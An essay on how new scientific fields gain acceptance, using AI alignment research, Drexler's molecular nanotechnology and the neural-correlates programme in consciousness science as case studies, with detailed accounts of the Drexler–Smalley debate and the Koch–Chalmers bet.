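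Researchers who wanted to avoid this treatment would do technical work first and write about it in language that neighbouring fields respected. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did roughly that. But Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether publicity and rudeness made much difference to either field. He says doubts about whether anyone could revive frozen people or build the machines might entirely explain both fields' slow growth.

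Open Philanthropy's grants followed similar reasoning. According to Ngo, it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university-affiliated groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Daniel Dewey, who worked on these grants, explained that agent foundations had not gained much support among AI researchers, so it would do little to attract new people. Ngo complains that this meant deferring to people who didn't yet take the risk seriously. A supporter of the entry view would say that the field needed to recruit those people.

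Supporters predict that some of the people who enter through the working question will later take up the founding one, with ordinary posts and public money. This prediction can be tested only if they set a deadline, because otherwise they could always say that the field isn't ready yet. A generation of researchers seems fair for most sciences. Alignment researchers who expect superintelligence within a decade can't wait that long, which is one reason Wentworth and Gao can agree about interpretability and still disagree about the field.

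### The results view

On the results view, a field generally gains acceptance by producing something that works. Most scientists have no time to judge another field's arguments, but they notice working results, and they lose papers and grants if they ignore them. Even if cryonicists had been much politer to cryobiologists, they would still have had no revived patients to show. Reviving one mammal would probably have helped them more than any amount of tact. A new label can at most help a field survive until it has results.

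Some of the best evidence for this comes from Ngo, though he uses it for a different point. He found that explaining alignment concepts to machine learning researchers before there was compelling evidence was laborious and usually unrewarding. Once language models could follow instructions and showed signs of situational awareness, the same researchers began using those concepts because they described the models better. Translating the ideas had achieved little by comparison. But an argument can sometimes win over an important person directly. Ngo believes that a talk on situational awareness at OpenAI was one of the main reasons its co-founder Ilya Sutskever moved into alignment research.

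Outside events can have the same effect as a finding. Another of Muehlhauser's cases is neoliberalism, whose early thinkers first met in 1938 and spent decades cultivating academics and journalists. Their major victories came only after the economic troubles of the 1970s, which many people took as a failure of the rival Keynesian theory. But the neoliberals could use the crisis only because they had a worked-out alternative and people to promote it, which fits the entry view. Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for their success may have been that their policies benefited big business, which paid to spread them.

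Replying to the first essay in Ngo's *What just happened?* series (2026), one reader offered the steam engine as a precedent, since engineers built engines more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. Another reader pointed out that James Watt owed his separate condenser to Joseph Black's research on heat, and that Thomas Savery's earlier engine drew on work by Denis Papin. But Black and Papin were closer to experimenters than to today's theorists, so the example still supports working with real systems over trying to settle the theory first.

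Machine learning researchers can easily produce demonstrations by using benchmarks, standard tests that let anyone compare rival systems by their scores. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that benchmarking created the conditions for deep learning but also discouraged researchers from exploring anything other than larger models. Wentworth complains about a similar problem. If scientists accept only what someone can demonstrate, they will favour questions that allow demonstrations.

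According to the results view, striking findings will win a field acceptance under almost any name, and no choice of words will keep it accepted without them. The view would be wrong if a field won lasting posts and public money through a new name alone, or if scientists kept excluding a field after it had produced results they could check.

### Where the three views disagree

The loss view depends most on why researchers dropped the founding question. They may have dropped it because of the reframing, or because nobody could make progress on it under any name. One way to tell is to look at people who kept working on it with private money. If they got nowhere for decades, the question was probably too hard, although a few people on small budgets can fail to solve a problem that a large field could solve. The same uncertainty now applies to agent foundations. Several readers of Ngo's retrospective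 doubted that the field had produced much, and one early contributor called it an extremely fun field without much connection to the AI systems that companies are building. Ngo would answer that very few people have seriously tried.

Another crux is whether researchers ever return to a deferred question. A return supports the entry view only if they used the training or standing they got from the working question. If a surprising discovery brought in outsiders instead, the return supports the results view. Often both will have happened, and then it matters whether people inside the field went back to the question before or after the discovery.

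It is also hard to tell whether a new name affects funding, because fields rarely change only their names. American physicists adopted "condensed matter" while they were changing what they said their research was for. The clearest evidence would come from a field where the same people did the same work under a new name and their funding changed. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants suggest that funding depends on more than the label, since MIRI and OpenAI both received money for AI safety but the amounts differed eightfold.

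The last question is whether careful methods can substitute for results. A field without findings can still show that it is careful by using controlled experiments, statistics and published protocols. On the entry view, this should earn the field some standing. On the results view, that standing won't last unless findings follow. The best test is a field with strict methods and no accepted findings, and parapsychology comes close to being one.

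## Molecular nanotechnology: a name adopted and a vision left out

Governments spent hardly any of their nanotechnology money on the machines Drexler had proposed, so the field seems at first to be the clearest case for the loss view. Drexler's supporters say that chemists and materials scientists adopted his term but dropped his idea because it threatened their funding, while many chemists say they dropped it because it doesn't work. If the chemists are right, the field lost only an unworkable idea, and the name made little difference.

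### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid and letting heat knock them together. They can't steer each molecule, so they choose ingredients and conditions that favour the reaction they want. Drexler wanted to use machines to bring the molecules together. He briefly explained how this would work in letters that Baum (2003) presented in *Nanotechnology*, an article in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society.

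In Drexler's scheme, which he called mechanosynthesis, a mechanical arm holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on an unfinished object. In one of his examples, the tool pushes a reactive carbon atom into a strained bond on the object. It then twists by 90 degrees to break half of the double bond between itself and the carbon, and pulls away to break the rest, leaving the carbon behind. Because the arm's position determines where the reaction happens, the chosen spot doesn't need to be more reactive than its neighbours, and molecules that would spoil the product never get near it.

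An assembler is a device that carries out many such steps under the control of a program. Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would bond atoms together "in virtually any stable pattern", a phrase that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. (Drexler co-founded the institute to prepare people for such technologies.) A single assembler would be too small to make anything useful in a human lifetime, so making useful things would require a great many of them. If an assembler can build almost any stable structure, it can build another assembler, and forty doublings would turn one into about a trillion.

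Small machines would also be fast. A part a millionth as long has a millionth of the distance to travel, so it can repeat its motion about a million times as often. Drexler expected the output from each kilogram of machinery to rise by the same factor.

Drexler needed a way to build the first assembler without another assembler, so he looked to biology, where cells already make molecular machines out of protein. In a 1981 paper, he argued that chemists who could design new proteins could make simple machines from them, then use those machines to make better ones. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), a history of American nanotechnology policy, treats this paper as Drexler's first outline of the idea.

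The first of Drexler's two main books, *Engines of Creation* (1986), was for the general public and was mostly about the consequences of assemblers, which he thought were almost inevitable. He wrote that they could make goods without pollution, extend life enormously and open up the solar system, but also that self-replicating machines were a basic threat to life on Earth. The second, *Nanosystems* (1992), grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT and was for engineers. It set out the physics of a desktop factory in which computers, conveyors and fixed arms would join molecules into small parts and small parts into larger ones, up to products that a person could hold. He calculated that suitably chosen reactions could run millions of times a second, about as reliably as the switches in a computer.

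The factory in *Nanosystems* could make copies of itself, but it didn't use swarms of roaming robots. By 2004, most people who had heard of nanotechnology had already heard of such robots. That year, Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that the robots were unnecessary because a machine "no more mobile than a desktop printer" would do the job better, as *The New Atlantis* reported in *Notes & Briefs*.

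### A programme defined by size

Politicians liked the idea early on. In 1992 Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who called molecular nanotechnology "a brand new approach to fabrication", according to *Reason* magazine's *It's a Small, Small World*. But it was Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, who turned nanotechnology into a government programme. He had started in 1991 with a programme of about $3 million on making very small particles. McCray describes him as determined to rid the field of its exaggerated claims.

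Roco and two colleagues organised a workshop in 1997 to compare American research with foreign programmes. In March 1999 he asked White House officials for about $500 million a year. The end of the Cold War had left physical scientists without their best argument for public money. Roco and his allies offered a new argument, that Japan and Europe might reach the next industrial revolution first. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech on 21 January 2000. Congress approved $465 million that autumn, 72 percent more than the government had spent the year before.

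The initiative's officials needed a definition that a dozen agencies could use. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), their definition had three parts: research at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, structures with new properties because of their size, and the ability to control or manipulate matter at the atomic scale. None of these requires a machine that builds anything. The last part sounds like Drexler's vision, but an ordinary chemist could claim to meet it, since chemists control which atoms bond to which. Molecules, fine powders, thin films and the features on a computer chip all fell within the size range.

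Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2003 with a different definition. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) gives no range in nanometres and defines nanotechnology as the science and technology that will enable people to "understand, measure, manipulate, and manufacture" at the atomic and molecular levels. This wording suited Drexler very well, but it did not help him, because the initiative has no research budget of its own. It coordinates agencies that each fund work that fits their own missions, and none of them had a mission to build an assembler. The National Science Foundation, for instance, supports university science, and the Department of Energy runs large facilities.

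For 2006, the agencies planned to spend $1,054 million in total, including $244 million on small devices and systems, $234 million on basic phenomena and $228 million on materials. Nanomanufacturing was to get $47 million, the least of the seven categories, and that money was not for Drexler's kind of manufacturing.

### Fear for the funding

Three months after Clinton's speech, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wanted researchers to stop, warning that self-replicating machines of the kind Drexler had described might escape and consume the living world, an outcome Drexler had called "grey goo".

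Drexler thinks the article turned the initiative's leaders against him. As *Apostolic Succession* (Toumey, 2005) summarises his account, they feared a public backlash and tried to prevent one by announcing that molecular manufacturing was impossible. Some evidence supports this account. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, was the initiative's most persuasive witness in Congress and became Drexler's main opponent. He openly worried that talk of dangerous machines would reduce public support for the field. "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology," he said. He also had a business to protect. In 2000 he had co-founded a company to make carbon nanotubes, for which its finance chief saw a market of $4–5 billion, according to Salon's *Nano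 Inc. vs. Nano Think*.

But McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's article affected the debate in Congress that summer. One senator mentioned the "hysteria and fear" over genetically modified food, but the money and support still came. The technical objections were also older than the article. In a *Los Angeles Times* interview from 1997, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a scientist who was very probably Smalley said that the two problems he often talked about were "fat fingers and sticky fingers". This was three years before Joy's article, and there was no initiative to defend yet. Fear for funding therefore can't be the source of the objections, though it may explain why Smalley repeated them so loudly.

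### The argument with Smalley

In September 2001, Smalley set out these objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in *Scientific American*. Its subheading included the question of how soon people would see Drexler's robots, followed by "The simple answer is never."

Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler would not have room for all the fingers it needed. In a chemical reaction, each atom affects its neighbours, so he thought the assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom near the place where it was working. Those fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be about as big as the things they had to hold.

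The "sticky fingers" problem is that atoms bond, so a finger able to pick up an atom might not be able to release it in the right place.

Drexler replied in April 2003 with an open letter that accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. Drexler said he had proposed positioning reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to one another without help, and had never proposed picking up loose atoms with fingers. He argued that an assembler would not need fingers, because enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in living things) and ribosomes (the cell's machines for making protein) do precise chemistry without them.

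*Chemical & Engineering News* printed this letter in December with three more. In his reply, Smalley apologised for any offence and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology. He took Drexler to have conceded that fingers wouldn't work. He added that fingers wouldn't work for larger building blocks either, because there would be more atoms to control, and then turned to the enzymes.

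Smalley agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme. But he asked where it would get its enzymes, and how it would select the right one and detect a broken one. He also wrote that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that used them could make only things that are stable in water. That would rule out crystals of silicon, steel, copper and aluminium, and most of what modern industry depends on. If Drexler had in mind enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, he was relying on a vast area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to explain it.

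Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes or water. He had mentioned enzymes only to show that precise chemistry needs no fingers. In the factory, conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, as liquid and heat do in a flask, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could imitate the helpful effects of a solvent or a catalyst. If a step gave the wrong product, the engineers would change the position or the ingredients, or choose something else to make. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes from liquids and vapours, so he saw no reason why careful positioning should rule any of them out.

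Smalley replied that you can't make molecules react as you want by pushing them together, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love that way. An arm controls only a few directions of movement, but a reaction depends on how dozens of atoms move at once. A push would usually produce some reaction, but not the one Drexler wanted. Smalley allowed that some reactions might work reliably this way, but he thought the list would be "very, very short". For anything more, the arm would need an enzyme-like tool at its tip, which would again require water. He ended by describing essays that Houston schoolchildren had written for a talk of his. Nearly half of the 30 he read assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

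Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley had described a machine that Drexler's technical work did not contain. Once Drexler pointed this out, Smalley moved on to enzymes. Smalley's claim that enzymes work only in water was also too strong. The National Research Council's reviewers later noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis works at an electrically charged boundary, not in an ordinary watery environment, and that researchers had found enzymes that work at extreme temperatures and pressures. These findings do not show that enzyme-like chemistry is possible in a vacuum.

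Smalley's point about the length of the list was much better. Drexler had promised reliable results "for suitably chosen reactants", and the whole proposal depends on how many such reactants exist. His factory might make most things if there are thousands, but almost nothing if there are five. Neither man could say how many there were, because hardly anybody had tried to find out.

The dispute over whether assemblers were possible left little room for that question. Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that the magazine was partly responsible. In their account, it and similar publications, which sit between research journals and the public press, recruited Drexler and Smalley into a two-sided contest that reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two irreconcilable positions. Both men were also doing boundary work, and the contest attracted readers. The magazine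 didn't start the disagreement, though, since Drexler had posted his open letter months earlier and was already pressing Smalley for an answer.

### What the National Academies concluded

The letters appeared on 1 December 2003, and President George W. Bush signed the nanotechnology Act two days later. Drexler had asked in both his letters for an independent scientific review. The bill had been set to include a study of molecular manufacturing, but according to *The New Atlantis*, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove it. The Act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up without machinery to place them. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, doubted that the study would touch Drexler's ideas. *Nanotechnology Now* reproduced his remark that neither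 legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

He was wrong about the study. The National Research Council's committee answered Congress's question in only a few pages. Self-assembly plainly works for materials and simple devices, because manufacturers already use it to make them. But simple self-assembly can't correct its mistakes, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. If each join has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, about 37 percent of objects with 10,000 joins will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 of those with 100,000 joins. Complex products therefore need some further control, and the committee chose to consider whether Drexler's kind of system could provide it.

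The National Research Council's committee did not find such systems impossible, and it accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science. It also described experiments in which researchers had already used a scanning tunnelling microscope to place atoms and make chemical bonds one at a time. One group had used the microscope's tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Another had removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and Australian researchers had used that method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

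The committee was much more doubtful about factories. It said that nobody could yet reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. Drexler had modelled parts that might be stable once they existed, but his models did not show how to make them, and his arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. The committee placed his work outside both ordinary science and ordinary engineering. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket, which turned out to be right, and to the space elevator, which nobody has built.

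It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the long-term theory. Drexler later summarised this as a finding that research in his direction deserved support, which is fair but more positive than the original. Adam Keiper, the editor of *The New Atlantis*, wrote in January 2010 that no federal research funds had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, including the exploratory experiments that the committee had called for.

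### Was the word captured?

In Drexler's own account, he put forward a bold goal and a word for it, the word attracted excitement and then money, and specialists relabelled their existing work to get a share. He says that after Joy's article frightened them, they pushed the original goal out of the definition. By 2003 he was calling the word "little more than a marketing term", as quoted in *"Nano" a Gigantic Label*. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who became president of the Foresight Institute in 2009, gives a harsher account. His book *Where Is My Flying Car?* treats nanotechnology as an example of how central funding helps established researchers shut out newcomers.

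The relabelling certainly happened. Stan Williams, who led a research group at Hewlett-Packard, told Toumey that he first named it "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the bad associations of "nanotechnology", and that he and his colleagues later adopted the word because the public was using it widely. There is also good evidence that the initiative's promoters borrowed from Drexler's vision of the future. In 1998 Neal Lane, soon to be Clinton's science adviser, told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an image that McCray traces directly to Drexler.

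But the capture story also requires that somebody intended the money for Drexler's machines. *The New Atlantis* has argued that Congress clearly wanted some of it spent on molecular manufacturing, citing, for example, a Republican senator who compared nanotechnology to building a sculpture atom by atom. That is thin evidence of what Congress as a whole wanted. Trent Lott, another Republican senator, praised the initiative because it might bring research facilities to Mississippi. Roco, who had written the plan, had been funding research on small particles since 1991.

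The physicist Richard Jones, the capture story's best critic, called it "hugely misleading at almost every point" in a comment on a post by Keiper at *The New Atlantis*. *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones 2011) gives a fuller version of his criticism and lists a long series of older fields that came together under the label. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word in 1974 for very precise machining, and a British programme with "nanotechnology" in its name began in 1988. The idea that materials behave differently when they are very thin goes back at least to experiments on glass fibres in 1920, and the chemistry of fine particles is older still.

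Jones thinks these fields joined up because each had something the others lacked. Molecular electronics, which aims to make circuits from single molecules, promised a lot but had few products. Materials science had products, such as the coatings on stain-resistant trousers, but little glamour. Sharing a name made the promises of molecular electronics more believable and gave materials science some of their appeal. He also points to changes outside science. Companies such as AT&T had closed or shrunk the big laboratories that used to turn research into products, and universities were under pressure to do this work themselves by patenting inventions and starting companies.

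On this account, nobody hijacked Drexler's programme, because the initiative had never been his. Jones adds that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was American, and that the feud hardly mattered in China, Korea or Japan. This is a strong argument against blaming Washington. If assemblers had been feasible and only American politics had prevented them, somebody elsewhere would have had every reason to build one. The argument isn't conclusive, because governments abroad were watching the American budget and may have copied its priorities. Jones nevertheless calls it a serious mistake to write Drexler out of the history.

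The Department of Energy had its own reasons for using the label, which support Jones. *The ennobling unity of science and technology* (Eisler, 2013) describes an office there that paid for materials research and large facilities in the 1990s. Its work on new facilities was going slowly, and it had to pay for X-ray sources that biologists wanted to use while the National Institutes of Health contributed little. Its scientists needed to show that their work benefited Americans, and "nanotechnology" was one of several equally good names they considered for repackaging materials science. The department had also been helping Smalley since about 1980, and it supported the apparatus he and his colleagues used to find the first fullerene in 1985, a year before *Engines of Creation* came out. Its officials would probably have paid for much the same research under another name without Drexler's writing.

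Toumey tested another part of the standard history. Nearly everybody, including Drexler, traces nanotechnology to a 1959 talk at Caltech in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined arranging atoms one by one. According to one attendee, most of the audience thought he was trying to be funny. Toumey found three citations of the published talk in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. He then wrote to the scientists behind the instruments that let people see and move atoms. Gerd Binnig, Heinrich Rohrer, Calvin Quate and Don Eigler all said Feynman had not influenced their work. Only Eigler had read the talk beforehand, and he had half forgotten it.

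Drexler's 1981 paper also had little apparent influence. It never received more than five citations in a year during the period when researchers built the atomic force microscope and first moved single atoms. Rohrer told Toumey that he knew of no one doing respectable work in the field whom Drexler had influenced. Citation counts would miss a teenager who read *Engines of Creation* and became a chemist, and Smalley shows that such readers existed. But the counts suggest that the research grew mainly from new instruments, and that both Feynman and Drexler supplied a story for it afterwards. Drexler has largely accepted this, telling Toumey that he would never claim to have inspired most of what people now call nanotechnology.

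So chemistry seems to explain more than the name does. Nobody found a way to build even the first crude assembler, in America or anywhere else, and a different name would not have provided one. The new name and the money behind it probably did harm Drexler in a smaller way. Once nanotechnology was a billion-dollar programme, people with something to lose found his ideas embarrassing and had an incentive to keep officials from looking at them. The experiments the 2006 committee wanted would have been cheap by the initiative's standards, and they could have shown how short Smalley's list was. Drexler made this worse for himself if Muehlhauser is right that his circle courted the public too early, and Williams complained of spending a huge amount of energy over 15 years keeping his distance.

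### Who pursues the vision now

Very few people still work directly on general-purpose molecular manufacturing, and they rely mostly on private money. Zyvex Labs, a Texas company, named the assembler as its main technical goal in one of its papers. It has since concentrated on patterning silicon by removing single hydrogen atoms, a method the 2006 committee had singled out. The question has also lost standing. MIT awarded Drexler a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology in 1991, but by 2005 Eigler was saying that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions were "wrong at best".

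Protein design, the first step in Drexler's plan, has done far better than the last. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed designing proteins from scratch and argued that this might be easier than predicting how natural proteins fold, since a designer can choose one that folds predictably. Carl Pabo, who followed Drexler's suggestions closely in a 1983 article in *Nature*, told Toumey that Drexler was a key source of his motivation. William DeGrado, another pioneer, found the paper only after he had begun, but regards it as an early statement of the field's aims. Protein design is now an established science with public funding, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

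Chemists also build molecular machines, and Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the same prize for this work in 2016. Other researchers fold DNA into shapes and simple moving devices. Christof Niemeyer, a German biochemist who builds with DNA, cited Drexler's 1981 paper nine times in seven years, though only for the general idea. Jones noted in 2010 that Drexler himself was looking to DNA as the way forward.

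Few of these machines look like the gears and conveyors of *Nanosystems*. Jones thinks the reason is physical. In water at that scale, everything shakes violently and sticks together, and biological machines work by exploiting these effects, which an engineer would try to suppress. He argues that Drexler was right to take cells as proof that molecular machines are possible but drew the wrong lesson about how to design them. The researchers who took cells as their model have journals, professorships and public grants. They mostly want to make a particular drug, sensor or catalyst, and hardly any are trying to build a machine that could make everything else.

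## Consciousness research and the search for neural correlates

In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, and Christof Koch, a young neuroscientist, proposed that their colleagues look for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness. They wrote that the harder question of how that activity could feel like anything was best left on one side "for the moment". The officials who ran the National Nanotechnology Initiative never promised to return to Drexler's machines, but Crick and Koch's wording came closer to such a promise. More than thirty-five years have passed, which is long enough to check whether anyone returned to the question.

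### Why scientists avoided the subject

In the early twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists tried to make psychology scientific by excluding everything mental. *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* recounts that they threw out attention, memory and imagery along with consciousness. Cognitive scientists later brought most of these topics back. They studied perception in great detail but made little effort to learn what makes a perception conscious. The *International Dictionary of Psychology* dismissed consciousness with the words "Nothing worth reading has been written about it" (quoted in New Scientist, 2018).

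Crick and Koch partly blamed behaviourism, but they also thought that most researchers could not see any useful way to approach the problem.

*A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* traces the modern field to work from the 1950s to the 1970s on patients with amnesia, split brains and blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They can point fairly accurately at objects in the blind part of their view while denying that they see anything. All three groups responded sensibly to things they said they were not seeing or had never seen. So there was already good evidence that the brain does a lot without consciousness, but hardly anybody had built a research programme around the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

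### What Crick and Koch set aside

Crick and Koch began by listing topics they would not discuss, because people had wasted so much time arguing about them. They declined to define consciousness because any definition would probably mislead until people understood the problem better. They thought it was too early to ask what consciousness is for, and not useful to argue about whether an octopus or a fly has it. They also put off self-awareness and questions about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as whether one person sees the same red as another.

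That left the assumption that, at any moment, some active neurons correlate with consciousness and others do not. It also left the questions of where the correlated neurons are, whether they are of a particular type, how they connect to other neurons, and whether they fire in a special way.

Crick and Koch chose to start with vision, which they called a somewhat arbitrary personal choice. They also had practical reasons, since monkeys see much as people do and scientists already knew a lot about the visual system. The choice was risky because studying vision would help explain pain or emotion only if all forms of consciousness share one mechanism, or a few, and they admitted that this assumption was tentative.

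Crick and Koch's own theory was about how the brain assembles a single object from separate features. Different areas of the cortex respond to a face's colour and its movement, and nobody had found one area that combines all the features. Crick and Koch suggested that all the neurons responding to the same object fire in step, roughly 40 to 70 times a second, and that this puts the object into short-term memory. Later evidence went against the idea that this rhythm is uniquely tied to consciousness. But they had described their theory as a programme for research, which other people could follow without believing the theory.

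They did not see themselves as abandoning the founding question, which they thought might shrink while they worked on something else. They wrote that any adequate theory should explain how we see colour at all. They also suspected that consciousness seems strange mainly because we have no experience of machines that handle so much information at once, and that much of the mystery might disappear once people could build and understand such machines.

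### Framing, fame and instruments

*What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness* makes the strong claim that the framing finally let neuroscientists apply for funding by saying they were looking for correlates, without the stigma of studying subjective experience directly, which had been bad for careers. Seth, He and Hohwy (2015), the editors who launched the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, also treated the 1990 paper as the turning point, and their opening *Editorial* called it the rebirth of the subject as a serious enterprise.

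The best evidence against this claim dates from 1902, long before Crick and Koch. That year a scientist named Minot told readers of *Science* that the time had come to treat consciousness "as a strictly biological problem", according to *Consciousness science* (2025), a review in *Frontiers in Science*. Crick and Koch could have used the same wording, but behaviourists took over psychology soon after Minot's appeal, so calling consciousness a biological problem can't have been enough to gain acceptance.

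Crick had the standing to take a professional risk. He had moved to California in 1976 and worked on vision before turning to consciousness in the late 1980s, when many scientists still considered it unscientific. *Francis Crick, cross-worlds influencer* describes him organising the field as well as writing about it. He helped bring the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland to San Diego when their interests were unfashionable. A graduate student with the same ideas would probably have had more trouble.

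Brain imaging is the other usual explanation, and the review in *Frontiers in Science* gives it part of the credit. Imaging explains the field's later growth better than it explains the 1990 paper. The main experiments Crick and Koch discussed used electrodes in cats and monkeys, and some appeared in print as early as 1981. Koch already had grants from the US Air Force's research office and the National Science Foundation, though perhaps not for studying consciousness.

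The framing probably mattered mostly because there were now experiments it could organise. Minot could tell biologists that consciousness was a problem for them to study, but Crick and Koch could also tell them what to measure. With only one success and one failure to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the wording from the effects of fame and instruments with much confidence.

### What counts as a neural correlate

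A neural correlate of consciousness is the minimal neural activity sufficient for a particular experience. In *Towards the Neuronal Correlates of Consciousness*, Koch similarly wrote of the minimal brain mechanisms responsible for a specific percept, thought or memory.

The correlate must be both sufficient and minimal. A whole working brain is sufficient for seeing a red square, so without the word "minimal" the search would end immediately. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but a stroke can destroy it without much effect on consciousness, so it isn't part of the correlate. Other parts are necessary but not specific to any experience. People need a system in the midbrain to stay awake, but Crick and Koch said that treating it as the seat of consciousness was like thinking the essential part of a television is its electrical supply.

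To find a correlate, researchers need the experience to change while everything else stays the same. Binocular rivalry comes close to this. An experimenter shows a horizontal grating to one eye and a vertical grating to the other. Although neither image changes, people see the two gratings alternate every second or so rather than blend.

A neuron that fires steadily throughout is responding to the light entering the eyes, while one that fires only when the person sees the horizontal grating might belong to the correlate. Researchers recorded from single neurons in monkeys trained to press one of two keys to show which grating they were seeing. In the first visual area of the cortex, most neurons kept firing the same way when the perceived grating changed, but some tended to change with it. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), when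 the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis described rivalry in 1996, Crick was so excited that he predicted success by the end of the century.

However, a monkey that presses the correct key has also noticed a change, decided what it saw and prepared a movement. The neurons involved in these steps also switch in time with the percept, so they pass the rivalry test even if they contribute nothing to the experience. In the title of a 2014 rivalry study, Frässle and colleagues stated that frontal activity "relates to introspection and action but not to perception".

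Experimenters can stop asking participants for reports, but then they need other evidence of what the participants experienced. If they accepted no behaviour as evidence, they could not begin searching for neural correlates.

### Why a correlate is not an explanation

Suppose researchers solved all of this and found a group of neurons that fired whenever someone saw red and at no other time. They could then tell from a recording when someone saw red, but they still wouldn't know why the activity feels like anything, or why it feels like seeing red rather than smelling coffee.

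The philosopher David Chalmers named this difficulty the hard problem in the mid-1990s. To explain memory, a scientist has to find the mechanism the brain uses to store and retrieve information. Chalmers thinks consciousness is different because someone could know every mechanism in the brain and still ask why its activity comes with experience. He told New Scientist that consciousness may even be fundamental, with no explanation at all. Crick and Koch expected the puzzle to fade as people understood the brain better, and nobody has shown that it won't.

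People who thought the hard problem was confused and people who thought it was the only interesting question could work on the same recordings, because the search for correlates didn't require them to settle that disagreement. Chalmers also hoped that correlates would bring scientists closer to an explanation. He and Koch helped establish the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, the field's main society, so the best-known advocate of the founding question was part of the field almost from the start. But he was a philosopher, and the experimenters mostly kept to their working question.

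### The bet

In June 1998, during the association's conference in Bremen, Koch bet Chalmers a case of fine wine that someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Both men later forgot the exact terms, but Per Snaprud, a Swedish journalist who had interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet, found his recording of the interview. In it, Chalmers said that the signature had to be "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", probably fewer than ten.

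Researchers soon proposed so many candidates that Chalmers, in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, compared them to the many particles in physics and called them a "neural correlate zoo". The early candidates did badly. One was the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells under the cortex that Crick and Koch had favoured. In a case published in 2014, doctors stimulated a woman's claustrum and she stared blankly until they stopped. But another patient stayed fully conscious after encephalitis destroyed his.

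By 2018 Koch preferred a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex and argued that the connections between its neurons might count as intrinsic properties. Chalmers replied that these were properties of a network. Koch conceded that he was unlikely to win the bet. He settled it in June 2023 at a New York event that drew more than 800 people, according to The New York Times (2023).

The bet Koch lost was about the working question, and even an outright win would have left the hard problem unsolved. In those 25 years the field had gained a journal and a steady supply of experiments without finding what it was looking for, which is a difficulty for the results view. Supporters of that view could answer that the field had produced other results, such as a measure of consciousness for patients who can't respond. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and calculate how complex the brain's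 electrical response is. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (Boly, 2026) describes the measure as moving towards clinical use.

### Two theories on trial

At the same event, researchers presented the first results of an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the study in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

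Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems, including those for memory, speech and planning. In their account, the broadcast starts with a sudden amplification called ignition, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part in it. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified. He asks what a physical system would need in order to have them, and concludes that consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a whole. He measures this power with a quantity called phi, which he expects to be highest towards the back of the cortex.

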